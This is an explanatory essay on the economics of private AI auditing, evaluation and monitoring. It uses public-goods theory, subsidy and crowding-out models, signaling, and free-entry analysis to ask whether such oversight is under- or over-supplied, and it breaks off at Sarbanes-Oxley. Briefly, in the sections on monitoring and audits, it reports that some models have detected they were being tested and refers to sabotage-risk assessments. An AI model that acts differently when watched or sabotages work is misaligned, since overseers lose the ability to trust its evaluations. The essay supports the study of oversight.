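# Private AI Auditing, Evaluation and Monitoring: Is There Too Little or Too Much?

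## What AI oversight services are, who pays for them and who benefits

AI oversight services are checks on artificial intelligence systems and the companies that build them. Some measure what a system can do, some compare a company's conduct with its promises, and some monitor systems already in use. Nonprofits, startups, consultancies, security firms, insurers and government institutes supply them. The results matter to the developer, to businesses deciding whether to buy, to regulators, and to people who never use the product but could be harmed if it goes badly wrong.

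Much of the benefit of AI oversight services goes to people who don't pay for them, which is a standard reason for economists to expect too little oversight. Economists also have reasons to expect too much of it, or the wrong kind, for instance when a company buys an audit mainly to look safe. Which reasons are stronger depends on the service, who pays for it, and what "too little" means.

### Audits, evaluations and monitoring

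In a third-party audit, an outside body checks a company's systems, practices or claims against a standard. In an early example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote a report on the risk that its AI might commit sabotage. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, reviewed the report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count that review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. They also wrote that auditing in their full sense, with deep access to non-public information about a company, did not exist as of December 2025.

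An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An auditor may later compare the result with a standard. In September 2026, for example, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Developers run most evaluations themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 system cards (the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks) and found 519 evaluations, 68% of them internal.

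Monitoring is the ongoing observation of a system or its developer. Anthropic's tool Clio, for example, extracts aggregate patterns from people's conversations with the company's models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why tests before release cannot replace monitoring. The same input can produce different outputs, real users behave in ways that laboratory testers don't anticipate, and some models have detected that they were being tested. The paper distinguishes six kinds of monitoring, ranging from checking whether the system still works as intended to tracking its large-scale effects on human flourishing.

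People in the industry use these terms loosely. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complains in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that "AI audit" can mean a review of a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes, which are different jobs. A count of "AI audits" therefore means little unless it specifies what the auditors examined.

### Who does the work and who pays

METR is one of several nonprofits that concentrate on the most advanced models. Startups more often work for the businesses that use AI. The startup Humane Intelligence, for example, builds tests for systems such as an AI agent that decides whether a customer's appeal against an insurance decision is valid. No ready-made test exists for that agent, so the startup and its client have to work out what a good result would be. Older firms have also expanded into the field. A-LIGN came from cybersecurity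 and compliance, and in 2026 Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture set up an evaluation practice (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). Insurers have an interest because they pay when things go wrong. The AI Underwriting Company has proposed a standard that would let insurers offer better terms to businesses using audited models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, and according to Brundage and colleagues they have found safety problems that developers then fixed.

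Developers are one of four sources of funding for AI oversight services. They pay for some outside checks and permit others without paying for them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer sets the terms in both cases because it holds the data and logs and controls access to the model.

Donors fund much of the nonprofit work. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in roughly six months of 2026. It accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading developers, but it does use a significant quantity of free tokens (units of model usage) that the companies provide, so it still relies partly on the companies it assesses. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, bases its proposal on the view that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's fundraising is compatible with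 that view, because one organization can be well funded even if philanthropy can't support the rest.

Customers pay when they want to know whether a product will work for them, as in the insurance example. Taxpayers fund the government institutes and some of the private work. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the British government committed £11 million to new methods of checking AI. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four approaches. Governments can build evaluations themselves, work with contractors or give grants to third parties, and AI companies can develop their own. In practice, funding comes from a mix of sources. METR's supporters include Britain's AI Security Institute, and METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

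### Benefits that the payer cannot keep

How well a market can supply a good depends on whether it is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the seller can keep out people who do not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the combinations. An oil reserve is rival and excludable, which makes it a private good. Ocean fish stocks are rival, but it is hard to keep people from fishing them. An academic journal is excludable but not rival, since any number of people can read it, so economists call it a club good. A stable climate is neither rival nor excludable, which makes it a public good.

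Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon, and the developer fixes the fault. Everyone the weapon might have harmed is safer. Protecting one person leaves no less protection for others, and the evaluator cannot withhold it from people who did not help pay for the evaluation. Each person therefore has a reason to free-ride, or let others pay. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same logic to companies and countries, because the costs of safety measures are private and no single company can capture the benefits.

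An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. The most obvious externality of a dangerous AI system is harm to the public, but competitors can suffer too. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island accident, which set back the whole nuclear industry, and the 2008 Chinese milk scandal, which led to years of distrust that spread to other companies. A careful AI developer therefore protects its rivals' reputations as well as its own, although it pays the full cost itself.

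A check on an AI system produces information and can also make the system safer. The information is a club good if the developer keeps the evaluator's report private or shows it only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. If the developer acts on the report, everyone still benefits from the reduced danger. Secrecy can therefore make the report easier to sell, but the main public benefit remains as hard to charge for as before.

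### The efficient level

More oversight is not always better, since evaluators' time and developers' attention have other uses. The efficient amount is the point at which one further unit is worth to everyone, taken together, exactly what it costs. With a private good each unit goes to one buyer, so only that buyer's valuation counts. With a public good everyone uses the same unit, so one has to add the valuations up:

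MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Each MB is the marginal benefit, or the value of one more unit to one person, and MC is the marginal cost. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, calls a version of this rule the fundamental rule of benefit-cost analysis, provided that the taxes paying for the good do not distort the economy. The economist Arthur Pigou thought that they usually do, and that governments should discount the benefits of public projects accordingly. On that view, the right amount of taxpayer-funded oversight is somewhat smaller than the simple rule implies.

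*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the rule to model private investment in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their systems. In the model, a benchmark's producer can keep a share α of its social value. The socially optimal level of investment is where marginal social benefit equals marginal cost, but the producer stops earlier, where α times the marginal social benefit equals marginal cost.

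The number of evaluations a developer buys can depend heavily on α. Suppose the first evaluation of a new model is worth $90,000 to everyone combined, each further one is worth $10,000 less than the one before, and each costs $20,000. The eighth is worth exactly what it costs, so the efficient number is eight. A developer that keeps half the benefit will buy six, while one that keeps a tenth will buy none, because even the first evaluation is worth only $9,000 to it.

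The conclusion that private producers underinvest follows from assuming that α is below one. This assumption is fair for many checks but fails for some. A benchmark that favors one company's product may win that company customers from a rival while giving the public almost no information, in which case the private gain exceeds the social gain. Esposito and Zhang expect both too few independent benchmarks and too many flattering ones.

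Under-supply means less oversight than the efficient amount, and over-supply means more. These terms are hard to apply to real companies because nobody can directly observe the marginal social benefit of, for example, a biological-weapons evaluation. The evidence for either is mostly indirect.

### Quantity, depth and disclosure

The amount of oversight covers three separate things: how many checks there are, how deep they go, and how much of the results is made public. If ten firms each run the same quick test on the same model without seeing internal records, there are too many checks and they are too shallow.

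In its roadmap, the UK government estimated that the British AI assurance market had 524 companies and contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market, and officials acknowledged that the quality of assurance across the market was unclear.

Brundage and colleagues grade the depth of an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which Brundage and colleagues consider technically and organizationally infeasible for now. Costs rise with each level, but buyers have trouble telling a deep audit from a shallow one. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) classes the abilities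 behind benchmark scores as a credence good, meaning one whose quality the consumer cannot directly assess. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients also have trouble judging the quality of assurance firms.

An evaluation can be deep even when little about it is disclosed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, has agreements that provide privileged access to models before and after release and confidential sharing of results, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). These agreements may well make the public safer, but confidential results don't help a business choose between two models.

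Full publication can make a test much less informative, because developers can train their models on any live questions the evaluator releases. Esposito and Zhang would therefore keep the questions secret but disclose the procedure, including who wrote the test and whether models already score near the maximum. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full findings to the company and the body that supervises evaluators, and require a structured public statement of the result and its limits.

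### How the benefit divides, service by service

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three uses for third-party testing: validating developers' claims, supporting procurement and increasing public trust. Developers will pay for the first and buyers for the second, but it is not obvious who would pay for the third. The benefits of individual services are similarly divided between paying customers and the public. Nobody has measured how large each share is, so the services below are ordered by a judgment about who would bear the loss if the check did not happen.

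| Service | Who gains | Share the payer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A firm monitors its own customer-service agent | Mostly the firm, through fewer errors and lost customers | Large |
| A business tests a vendor's system before buying | The business; other buyers too, if it shares the result | Large |
| A developer pays for a test of its defenses against theft | The developer, its users, and people whom a stolen model could harm | Middling |
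| An evaluator tests a model for catastrophic risks | Mostly outsiders | Small |
| A researcher publishes a new test method | Everyone in the field, including rivals | Very small |

Demand is not guaranteed even for the services at the top of the table. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said that customers have to want monitoring before anyone has an incentive to build it, and that companies have little reason to report the incidents it uncovers. A firm can get most of the benefit of monitoring its own agent without sharing what it learns.

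Developers get some benefit from catastrophic-risk evaluations. A disaster would damage a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, and cautious customers may prefer a tested model. But a company can lose no more than it owns, and the harm from a catastrophe could be far larger than that.

A published method is the hardest to charge for, because a rival can use it without paying and without preventing anyone else from using it. Public tests also become less useful as AI systems improve, so whoever funds one has to keep funding its replacements. Esposito and Zhang note that AI systems passed human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, within eighteen months of its introduction.

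Four positions on the market start from these facts. Some people argue that the market will supply too little oversight. Developers and customers get only part of the benefit, so they will buy too few checks, make them too shallow and publish too little. Others argue that it will supply too much oversight or the wrong kind, because companies will pay for duplicated or flattering checks that are worth more to them than to society. Supporters of a licensed private market want government to approve private bodies that assess AI systems or developers, called independent verification organizations, and to police their quality while they compete for work. Supporters of government provision want public agencies to do the most important checks themselves, because the benefits are public and auditors have a reason to please whoever pays them.

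## The case that private oversight is under-supplied

People who expect the market to supply too little oversight start from the economist Paul Samuelson's 1954 argument that no decentralized price system could settle on the right amount of a public good. In a passage quoted in *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017), he wrote that each person has a selfish interest in giving "false signals" by pretending to want the good less than he does.

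People whom a dangerous model could harm can free-ride by claiming that a test of the model is worth nothing to them. Developers could do the same if their share of the bill depended on how much they said they valued the test.

In *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's work on public goods, Hammond points out that the same problem undermines voluntary funding, and that Samuelson had no working method to replace markets. So the argument gives a reason to expect markets to supply the wrong quantity, but no reason to think a government would know the right one. Samuelson also conceded in 1955 that most real government activities blend private and public goods. An AI audit is such a blend, because the developer gets some of the benefit.

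### One developer buying an audit

Let q be the amount of audit effort, so a low q can mean few checks or shallow ones. Each unit of effort costs 1. The audit is worth 4√q to the developer, which gets fewer faults and more confident customers, and 16√q to everyone else. Because of the square root, each unit adds less value than the one before.

One more unit is worth about 2/√q to the developer, which stops buying when that equals the price:

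2/√q = 1, so q = 4

For everyone together the audit is worth 20√q, and one more unit is worth 10/√q:

10/√q = 1, so q = 100

A 4-unit audit produces benefits of 40 at a cost of 4, a net gain of 36. A 100-unit audit produces benefits of 200 at a cost of 100, a net gain of 100. The developer won't buy 100 units on its own, because they would cost 100 and only 40 of the benefits would go to the developer.

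An 80% subsidy closes the gap. The developer now pays 0.2 per unit and buys until 2/√q = 0.2, which gives q = 100. It spends 20 and comes out 20 ahead, compared with 4 before. If everyone else pays for the subsidy through taxes, they spend 80 and get 160, so they come out 80 ahead, compared with 32 before.

The right subsidy is 80% because outsiders get 80% of the benefit, and a government would have to know that share to set it. If the government thought the benefit to outsiders was half its true size, it would offer 67%, the developer would buy 36 units and the net gain would be 84. If it thought the benefit was double its true size, it would offer 89%, the developer would buy 324 units and the net gain would be 36, the same as with no subsidy. In this example, it is much safer to guess too low than too high.

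### When public money replaces private money

*On the private provision of public goods*, a 1986 paper by the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, models people who pay for a public good voluntarily. Each person divides an income between private consumption and gifts to the public good, taking everyone else's gifts as given. The paper proves that under weak assumptions there is exactly one equilibrium, meaning a set of gifts in which nobody wants to change their own. Earlier work had shown that such an equilibrium is inefficient.

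Economists were startled to find that when a government taxes givers a fixed sum each and spends the money on the public good, private gifts fall by the same amount (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007, *Twenty surprising years of BBV*). A giver who loses a dollar in tax can recover it by giving a dollar less, so total funding doesn't change. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020) explains that this neutrality requires the money to move among people who already contribute, and none of them to stop contributing as a result.

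In the audit example, government purchases would displace the developer's own even if the developer paid none of the tax. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes, shows that displacement is also complete when an extra dollar of private spending is always worth the same to the giver, as it is for the developer here. If the government uses general taxes to buy 3 units, the developer still wants 4 in total and buys only 1, so taxpayers have spent 3 and there is no more auditing than before. To reach 100 units this way, the government would have to buy all 100 itself, at a cost of 100 instead of the 80 it would spend on the subsidy. The subsidy costs less because it lowers the price of each further unit, which gives the developer a reason to buy more.

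Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested the theory on 108 economics students. In groups of three, each student chose how many of seven tokens to put into a shared fund. The equilibrium was three tokens each, although the group would have done best with six each. In some sessions everyone had to put in at least two tokens, which stood in for a tax. Under the theory, total contributions would have been the same with and without the tax. Instead, voluntary contributions fell by 71.5% of the tax, and by 84% in the last round that students played with each set of partners. Andreoni took the incomplete displacement as evidence that people get some private satisfaction from giving.

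The evidence from real charities is more mixed. In NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, Andreoni describes a study of more than 8,000 American charities, which found that donations fell by about three-quarters of the amount of government grants. But 70% of that fall came from charities doing less fundraising. In Britain, Andreoni and two colleagues compared charities that had received similar scores when they applied for lottery grants, only some of which won them. The grants raised the winners' total income and appeared to bring in more money from other sources, especially for small charities.

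*Government support and charitable donations* (2017) combined many earlier estimates. In experiments, an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less in donations, while in other data it was associated with 6 cents more. The 6-cent figure may hide some displacement because events such as disasters lead both governments and donors to give more. The British comparison largely avoids this problem and still found no complete displacement. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* also finds little evidence that government spending displaces donations.

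None of these studies covers AI companies. A nonprofit evaluator resembles the charities studied, so a government grant would probably add to its total funding, although the evaluator might then put less effort into fundraising. A developer buying audits for its own benefit is closer to the case the theory describes. It gets no warm feeling from paying an auditor, and it has a strong reason to stop if someone else pays for the same work.

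### Five developers and a shared test

Some oversight, such as a method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, is useful to several developers. Suppose total spending of G on the method is worth 4√G to each of five developers and 16√G to outsiders. A developer that considers only its own benefit will pay for more only until total spending reaches 4, no matter who has provided it. Once one developer has spent 4, the others have no reason to add anything.

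| Who decides | Benefit they count | Spending | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer separately | 4√G | 4 | 68 |
| A consortium of all five | 20√G | 100 | 260 |
| Someone who also counts outsiders | 36√G | 324 | 324 |

The consortium does far better than developers acting separately, but it is hard to hold together. Each member pays 20 and gets 40, a net gain of 20. If one developer refuses to join, the other four will spend 64 between them, because they now count only their own combined benefit, 16√G. The one that stays out gets 32 without paying, so each developer would prefer the others to form the consortium without it.

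The members could keep the method from anyone who doesn't pay, which would give each developer a reason to join. But a developer that still refused would go on releasing models without the test, and the public would bear some of the risk.

Developers could also subsidize each other. Faias and colleagues describe a 1994 result by Varian in which two contributors each pay part of the other's costs and, with the right subsidies, reach an efficient outcome. In the five-developer example, each could promise to match every dollar that any other put in. A dollar from one developer would then produce five dollars of spending, and each would want a total of 100. The consortium chooses the same amount, and in both cases no one counts the benefit to outsiders. A 44% subsidy would raise the consortium's spending from 100 to 324, while developers acting separately would need an 89% subsidy to reach the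 same total.

Adding more developers makes the shortfall larger. With ten of them, separate spending would still be 4, while the efficient amount would be 784.

Developers also have a reason to disclose little, since rivals can use a published method for free. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers have substantial influence over when outsiders with access to non-public information assess them, what the assessments cover and what the assessors publish. Developers can therefore commission the parts of an assessment that help them and leave out the parts that mostly help others.

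### The cost of auditing alone

An audit before release takes time. If a developer waits for its auditor while its rivals release, some customers will switch to the rivals and may not come back. A developer might be willing to wait if everyone else did too, but still refuse to wait alone.

In the single-developer example, suppose each unit of audit effort costs 1 in fees and another 1 in sales lost to rivals because of delay. The developer now buys audit effort until 2/√q = 2, which gives q = 1. The efficient level hardly changes, because rivals gain most of what the developer loses. It falls if the delay also hurts customers. In the extreme case, where customers bear the whole loss from delay and rivals gain nothing, the efficient level is 25.

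Paying the auditor's bill can't fix this. Even if audits were free, the developer would buy only 4 units, because delay would still cost it 1 per unit. A rule that made every developer wait equally long would remove the lost sales, but it would also bring purchases back only to 4 units, because the developer still wouldn't count the benefit to the public. Reaching 100 units requires both the rule and the 80% subsidy.

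How much delay matters depends on the type of check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews when something important happens, such as a new release, and monitor fast-changing parts of a system automatically. A release review can hold up a launch, but governance reviews and automatic monitoring of a released model usually won't, so the delay argument gives little reason to expect too few governance reviews or too little monitoring.

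### Tests for the most capable models

*The Benchmark Ceiling* applies the under-supply argument to benchmarks. Esposito and Zhang treat a test score as an imperfect signal of how good a model really is:

score = true quality + bias + noise/B

B is the validity of the test. When B halves, the noise doubles and its variance quadruples. A test loses validity as models improve, because a question that every leading model can answer doesn't distinguish between them. Neither does a question that none can answer, so the useful questions are close to the limit of what the best models can do, and that limit rises as they improve.

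According to Proposition 4 of the paper, private producers underinvest in tests because they keep only a share of a test's social value. This share is α, the appropriability parameter. A planner would maximize V(B) − C(I), where V is the value of a valid test to society and C(I) is the cost of investing I in it, while a private producer maximizes αV(B) − C(I). The audit example is a version of the same model with α = 0.2, so the producer keeps 20% of the social value.

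Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of valid tests to rise as models improve, because fewer people will be able to write questions that are hard enough. They support this with pay data from micro1, which recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, most of whom earned more per hour from this work than from their main job. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after the researchers controlled for field, credentials and experience. The value of a valid test also rises, because misjudging a model does more damage when people use it for more important things.

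The pay data are decent evidence that difficult questions are expensive when people write them. If AI systems take over much of the writing and checking, the cost might not rise in the same way. The data also can't show how large α is, a question Esposito and Zhang leave for future research.

When testing becomes both more valuable and more expensive, the loss from under-supply can grow even if the number of missing units doesn't. In the audit example, if the value and cost of each unit both doubled, the developer would still buy 4 units and the efficient level would still be 100, but the loss would double from 64 to 128 because each missing unit would matter more. If only the cost doubled, the efficient level would fall to 25 and the loss would halve. If the value doubled in this example, the loss would grow unless the cost at least quadrupled. The claim that the problem worsens at the frontier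 therefore holds up fairly well, provided that the value of testing is rising.

### Whether customers, large firms or donors fill the gap

Perhaps customers will pay for trust. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that uncertainty about risk is a major barrier to businesses adopting AI, and note that some AI vendors have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. They model a buyer who subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the expected return:

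risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how much the return might vary, and λ is how much the buyer dislikes that variation. A product with an expected return of 100 and σ = 60 is worth 70 to a buyer with λ = 0.5. If an audit reduces σ to 20, the product is worth 90 to this buyer, who would therefore pay up to 20 more for it.

That incentive may be large for services that help a business avoid its own losses. But the formula counts harm to other people only if something makes the buyer pay for it. A bank choosing an AI assistant wants to know how often the assistant gets account balances wrong, but it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help a terrorist. If customers' willingness to pay raised the developer's share of the audit's value from 4√q to 10√q, the developer would buy 25 units instead of 4, still only a quarter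 of the efficient amount. Moreira Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society adequately.

A large developer might also pay for more oversight because it has more to lose if the public turns against AI. This has some support in theory. Faias and colleagues cite a 1988 proof by Andreoni that when a group of potential contributors is large, only the richest contributes. A dominant developer could similarly fund a shared test even if smaller rivals paid nothing.

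Suppose that 10√q of the 16√q that goes to others in the audit example is protection for rivals' businesses. A developer that bought every one of those rivals would count 14√q as its own benefit and buy 49 units. Concern for the industry's reputation can't achieve more than that here, because the remaining benefit goes to people outside the industry. A monopoly would also be a poor way to get more auditing, given the harm that monopolies can do.

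Donors may have a better chance of filling the gap. A donor who cared about outsiders as much as about themselves would value q units at 16√q and fund 64 units. The developer would then buy none, but the net gain would be 96, close to the maximum of 100. One donor who was rich and generous enough could therefore solve most of the problem. With several donors, each can wait for the others to pay, although Andreoni's experiment suggests that people give more than the simplest theory predicts.

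Donors do best when they pay for work that the developer would not have bought anyway, such as a test whose results will be public. But they can't make a developer allow an audit or open its records. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers share non-public information with outsiders, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### Which assumptions matter

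The efficient level of auditing is 25 times what the developer buys in the example, but that ratio depends on the numbers chosen. If the audit were worth 4 ln q to the developer and 16 ln q to others, the developer would still buy 4, but the efficient level would be only 20. The size of the gap also depends on the developer's share of the benefit, the number of developers and the cost of delay. Audits can be under-supplied even if private money isn't completely displaced. Displacement mainly affects how expensive the shortage is to fix.

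There is too little oversight only if the developer gets less than the full benefit of the next unit and no law, customer or donor makes up the difference. A large total benefit to outsiders isn't enough. Suppose the developer buys four units of auditing, and they uncover every fault that could hurt outsiders. Outsiders would receive most of the total benefit, but a fifth unit would be worth nothing to them, so the developer would already be buying the right amount.

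More auditing also has to make people safer, which it won't do if the auditor misses the important faults or the developer ignores the findings. The developer's own benefit has to be a benefit to society as well. If an audit did nothing for safety and was worth 4√q to the developer only because it took customers from equally safe rivals, the developer would still buy 4 units, even though the efficient number would be zero.

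## The case that private oversight is over-supplied or misdirected

A developer profits from an audit that wins customers from equally safe rivals, but no one else benefits. Economists have found several settings in which people spend money on this kind of private gain, and most involve information, which is what auditors and evaluators sell. Some of their arguments imply that there will be too much oversight in total. Others imply that money will go to the wrong checks, so a market could have too many certificates and too few serious tests.

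### Certificates that make nothing safer

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a model of signaling in which workers pay for education even if it teaches them nothing useful. They do it because education is harder for less able workers, so employers can use it to identify the able ones. Similarly, an AI developer can have reason to pay for a safety certificate even if getting it doesn't make its systems safer, because less safe developers would find it harder to get.

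Suppose half the sellers of an AI product are careful and half are careless. Buyers will pay 10 for a product they believe is safe, 6 for one they believe is unsafe and 8 if they can't tell. A certificate costs a careful seller 3 and a careless one 5, because the careless one has more paperwork to put in order.

| Seller | Keeps if nobody has a certificate | Keeps with a certificate | Keeps without one, once buyers expect it |
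|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 |
| Careless | 8 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 6 |

Once buyers expect certificates, only careful sellers buy them. Careful sellers end up with 7 and careless ones with 6, but both would have had 8 without certificates. The certificates don't make any product safer, and buyers don't gain because they pay exactly what they think each product is worth. The money spent on certificates, an average of 1.5 per seller, is therefore wasted.

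A careful seller can't avoid this waste by refusing to get a certificate, because buyers would assume it was careless and pay only 6. But the waste depends on what buyers believe. If they assumed that a product without a certificate was average, a careful seller would get 8 without one and 7 with one, so a market without certificates would also be stable. A certificate that is useless to society can therefore become compulsory in practice just because buyers start asking for it.

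An 80% subsidy, which fixed the shortage in the single-developer example, would be harmful here. Certificates would cost careful sellers 0.6 and careless ones 1, so both would buy them. Buyers could no longer tell the two apart and would go back to paying 8, while the certificates would still cost an average of 4 to produce. The net value per seller would be 4, compared with 6.5 when only careful sellers bought certificates and 8 with no certificates.

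A certificate can be worth its cost if it changes how sellers behave. In the example, a careful seller keeps 1 more than a careless one, so a careless seller would reform if that cost less than 1. Suppose reform costs 0.5 and every careless seller reforms. All products now sell for 10 and every seller pays 3 for a certificate. The average seller keeps 6.75, which is still less than 8. But society gains overall if each careless product would have done more than 2.5 of harm to outsiders.

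Certificates can also change who buys which products. Suppose half the buyers are hospitals, which value a safe product at 14 and an unsafe one at 6, and the other half are hobbyists, who value any product at 6. On average, buyers still value a safe product at 10 and an unsafe one at 6. Without certificates, hobbyists get half the safe products, and the average product is worth 8 to its buyer. With certificates, hospitals buy all the safe products and the average rises to 10, a gain of 2 for a cost of 1.5.

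The signaling argument applies to general certificates that AI vendors show to corporate customers, especially if most vendors could pass without changing anything. It applies poorly when a test leads the developer to fix a fault. It also barely applies to confidential government testing, because customers never see the results, although a developer might still advertise that the testing took place.

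### Information that would come out anyway

Economists usually expect too little investment in new knowledge, because whoever discovers it can't keep all of its value. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes an incentive to invest too much, which is that knowing something before other people do can be very profitable even if the knowledge is useless to society.

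His example is an economy with one good, corn. Everyone has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if things go well or 80 if they go badly. The chance of a good year is 60%. People can trade claims to next year's corn, and each claim pays out only in a good year or only in a bad one. A good-year claim costs 0.3 units of today's corn and a bad-year claim costs 0.5.

A trader who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell claims to 80 units of corn in a bad year, which the trader knows are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. That buys claims to 133 units in a good year, so the trader will have 333 units next year instead of 200. If everyone had learned the news at once, prices would have adjusted and everyone would have had the same corn as before. Hirshleifer writes that "Information is of value only if it can affect action," so the community as a whole should pay nothing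 for this news, even though one trader would pay a lot for it.

He then lets people produce. Each person can give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 more next year, but must choose in advance whether the extra corn will arrive in a good year or a bad one. At the original prices, everyone prepares for a bad year. If they all learn that the year will be good, they switch, and society does gain. If only one person knows, they still prepare for a bad year, because others will still pay more for bad-year claims.

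Suppose five investment funds each pay for a private test of a new AI model a week before the developer publishes its own results. Each hopes to trade before the others. The funds have paid five times for information that everyone was about to get for free, and their tests have not made the model safer.

Hirshleifer distinguishes this sort of foreknowledge from discovery, which uncovers something that would otherwise stay hidden. A test that reveals a model's unnoticed ability to help with a biological weapon is a discovery, and it changes production if the developer adds a safeguard. His argument about foreknowledge therefore applies much better to investors' private tests and races to publish the first benchmark scores than to evaluations for catastrophic risks. Even an investor's test can help the public, since a trader who has bet against a company has a reason to publicize its faults.

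### Enforcers who keep the fines

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed letting private firms catch lawbreakers and keep the fines. Landes and Posner argued in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) that these firms would enforce the law too much.

Suppose a violation does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in ten. A fine of $10,000 makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. The government sets the fine high to deter people without paying to catch most of them. But a private enforcer who collects the fine will spend up to $10,000 to catch one more offender, even though preventing a violation is worth only $1,000. If private firms catch one in five, the expected penalty rises to $2,000, which may discourage useful activities that carry a small risk of breaking the rules.

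The government could lower the fine to make enforcement less profitable. But in Landes and Posner's model, even at the best fine for private enforcement, private enforcers catch a larger share of offenders than a public enforcer would choose to catch at that fine.

Government agencies can have the same problem, because it comes from how enforcers earn their money. Lemos and Minzner (2014) argue that public enforcers who keep some of what they collect will bring more cases and put winning money ahead of court orders that would stop the bad conduct. They think these effects will often be undesirable where the risk of over-enforcement is high.

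The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky replied to Landes and Posner in 1980 that private enforcers may also do too little. They have to cover their costs from fines, and an offender can't pay more than it owns. An enforcer also earns nothing from a violation it deters. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion risks causing $1 trillion of harm. A private enforcer could collect at most 1% of the harm, so an expensive investigation might not be worthwhile for it.

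Most AI evaluators are funded by fees, grants and donations, so this debate doesn't directly apply to them. The debate would apply to a scheme that paid auditors a share of the penalties for violations they found. That scheme would probably produce too many cases about violations that are cheap to pursue and easy to prove, such as late paperwork, and too few investigations of catastrophic risks.

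### More auditors than the work needs

Suppose ten companies will each pay $100,000 a year for a standard AI certificate. Each audit costs $40,000 to carry out, so the ten together leave a margin of $600,000. Running an audit firm costs another $200,000 a year. One firm could do all the work, but three will enter the market, because each can cover its costs with a third of the customers. The second and third firms add $400,000 a year in costs without increasing the number of audits.

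Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, call this the business-stealing effect. When a market has N firms, the value to society of one more is

W′(N) = π + N(P − c′)(dq/dN)

Here π is the new firm's profit, P is the price, c′ is the cost of producing one more unit, and dq/dN is the change in each existing firm's output. If the new firm takes sales from its rivals, dq/dN is negative and the new firm's profit exceeds its value to society, so too many firms enter.

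In one of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best. Even with more than twice the best number of firms, the market loses only 7.8% of the value it could produce in the first case and 3.8% in the second.

The result can reverse when firms sell different things, because a newcomer adds variety but can't charge for its full value. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) also shows that too few firms enter when each newcomer increases its rivals' business. Companies that sell the same certificate against the same standard are close to the business-stealing case. But there are probably too few evaluators that add variety by looking for dangers nobody else tests for, and too few that publish their methods, which may bring their rivals more work.

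Competition can also lower the quality of auditor training. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, point to two early programs for certifying AI auditors, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the International Algorithmic Auditors Association. They expect more programs to appear and warn that these may compete by offering cheaper, faster, lower-quality training.

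### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost

Some of the best evidence on excessive auditing comes from American accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404, a public company's managers must assess the controls that keep its accounts accurate, and at most larger companies an outside auditor must report on that assessment.

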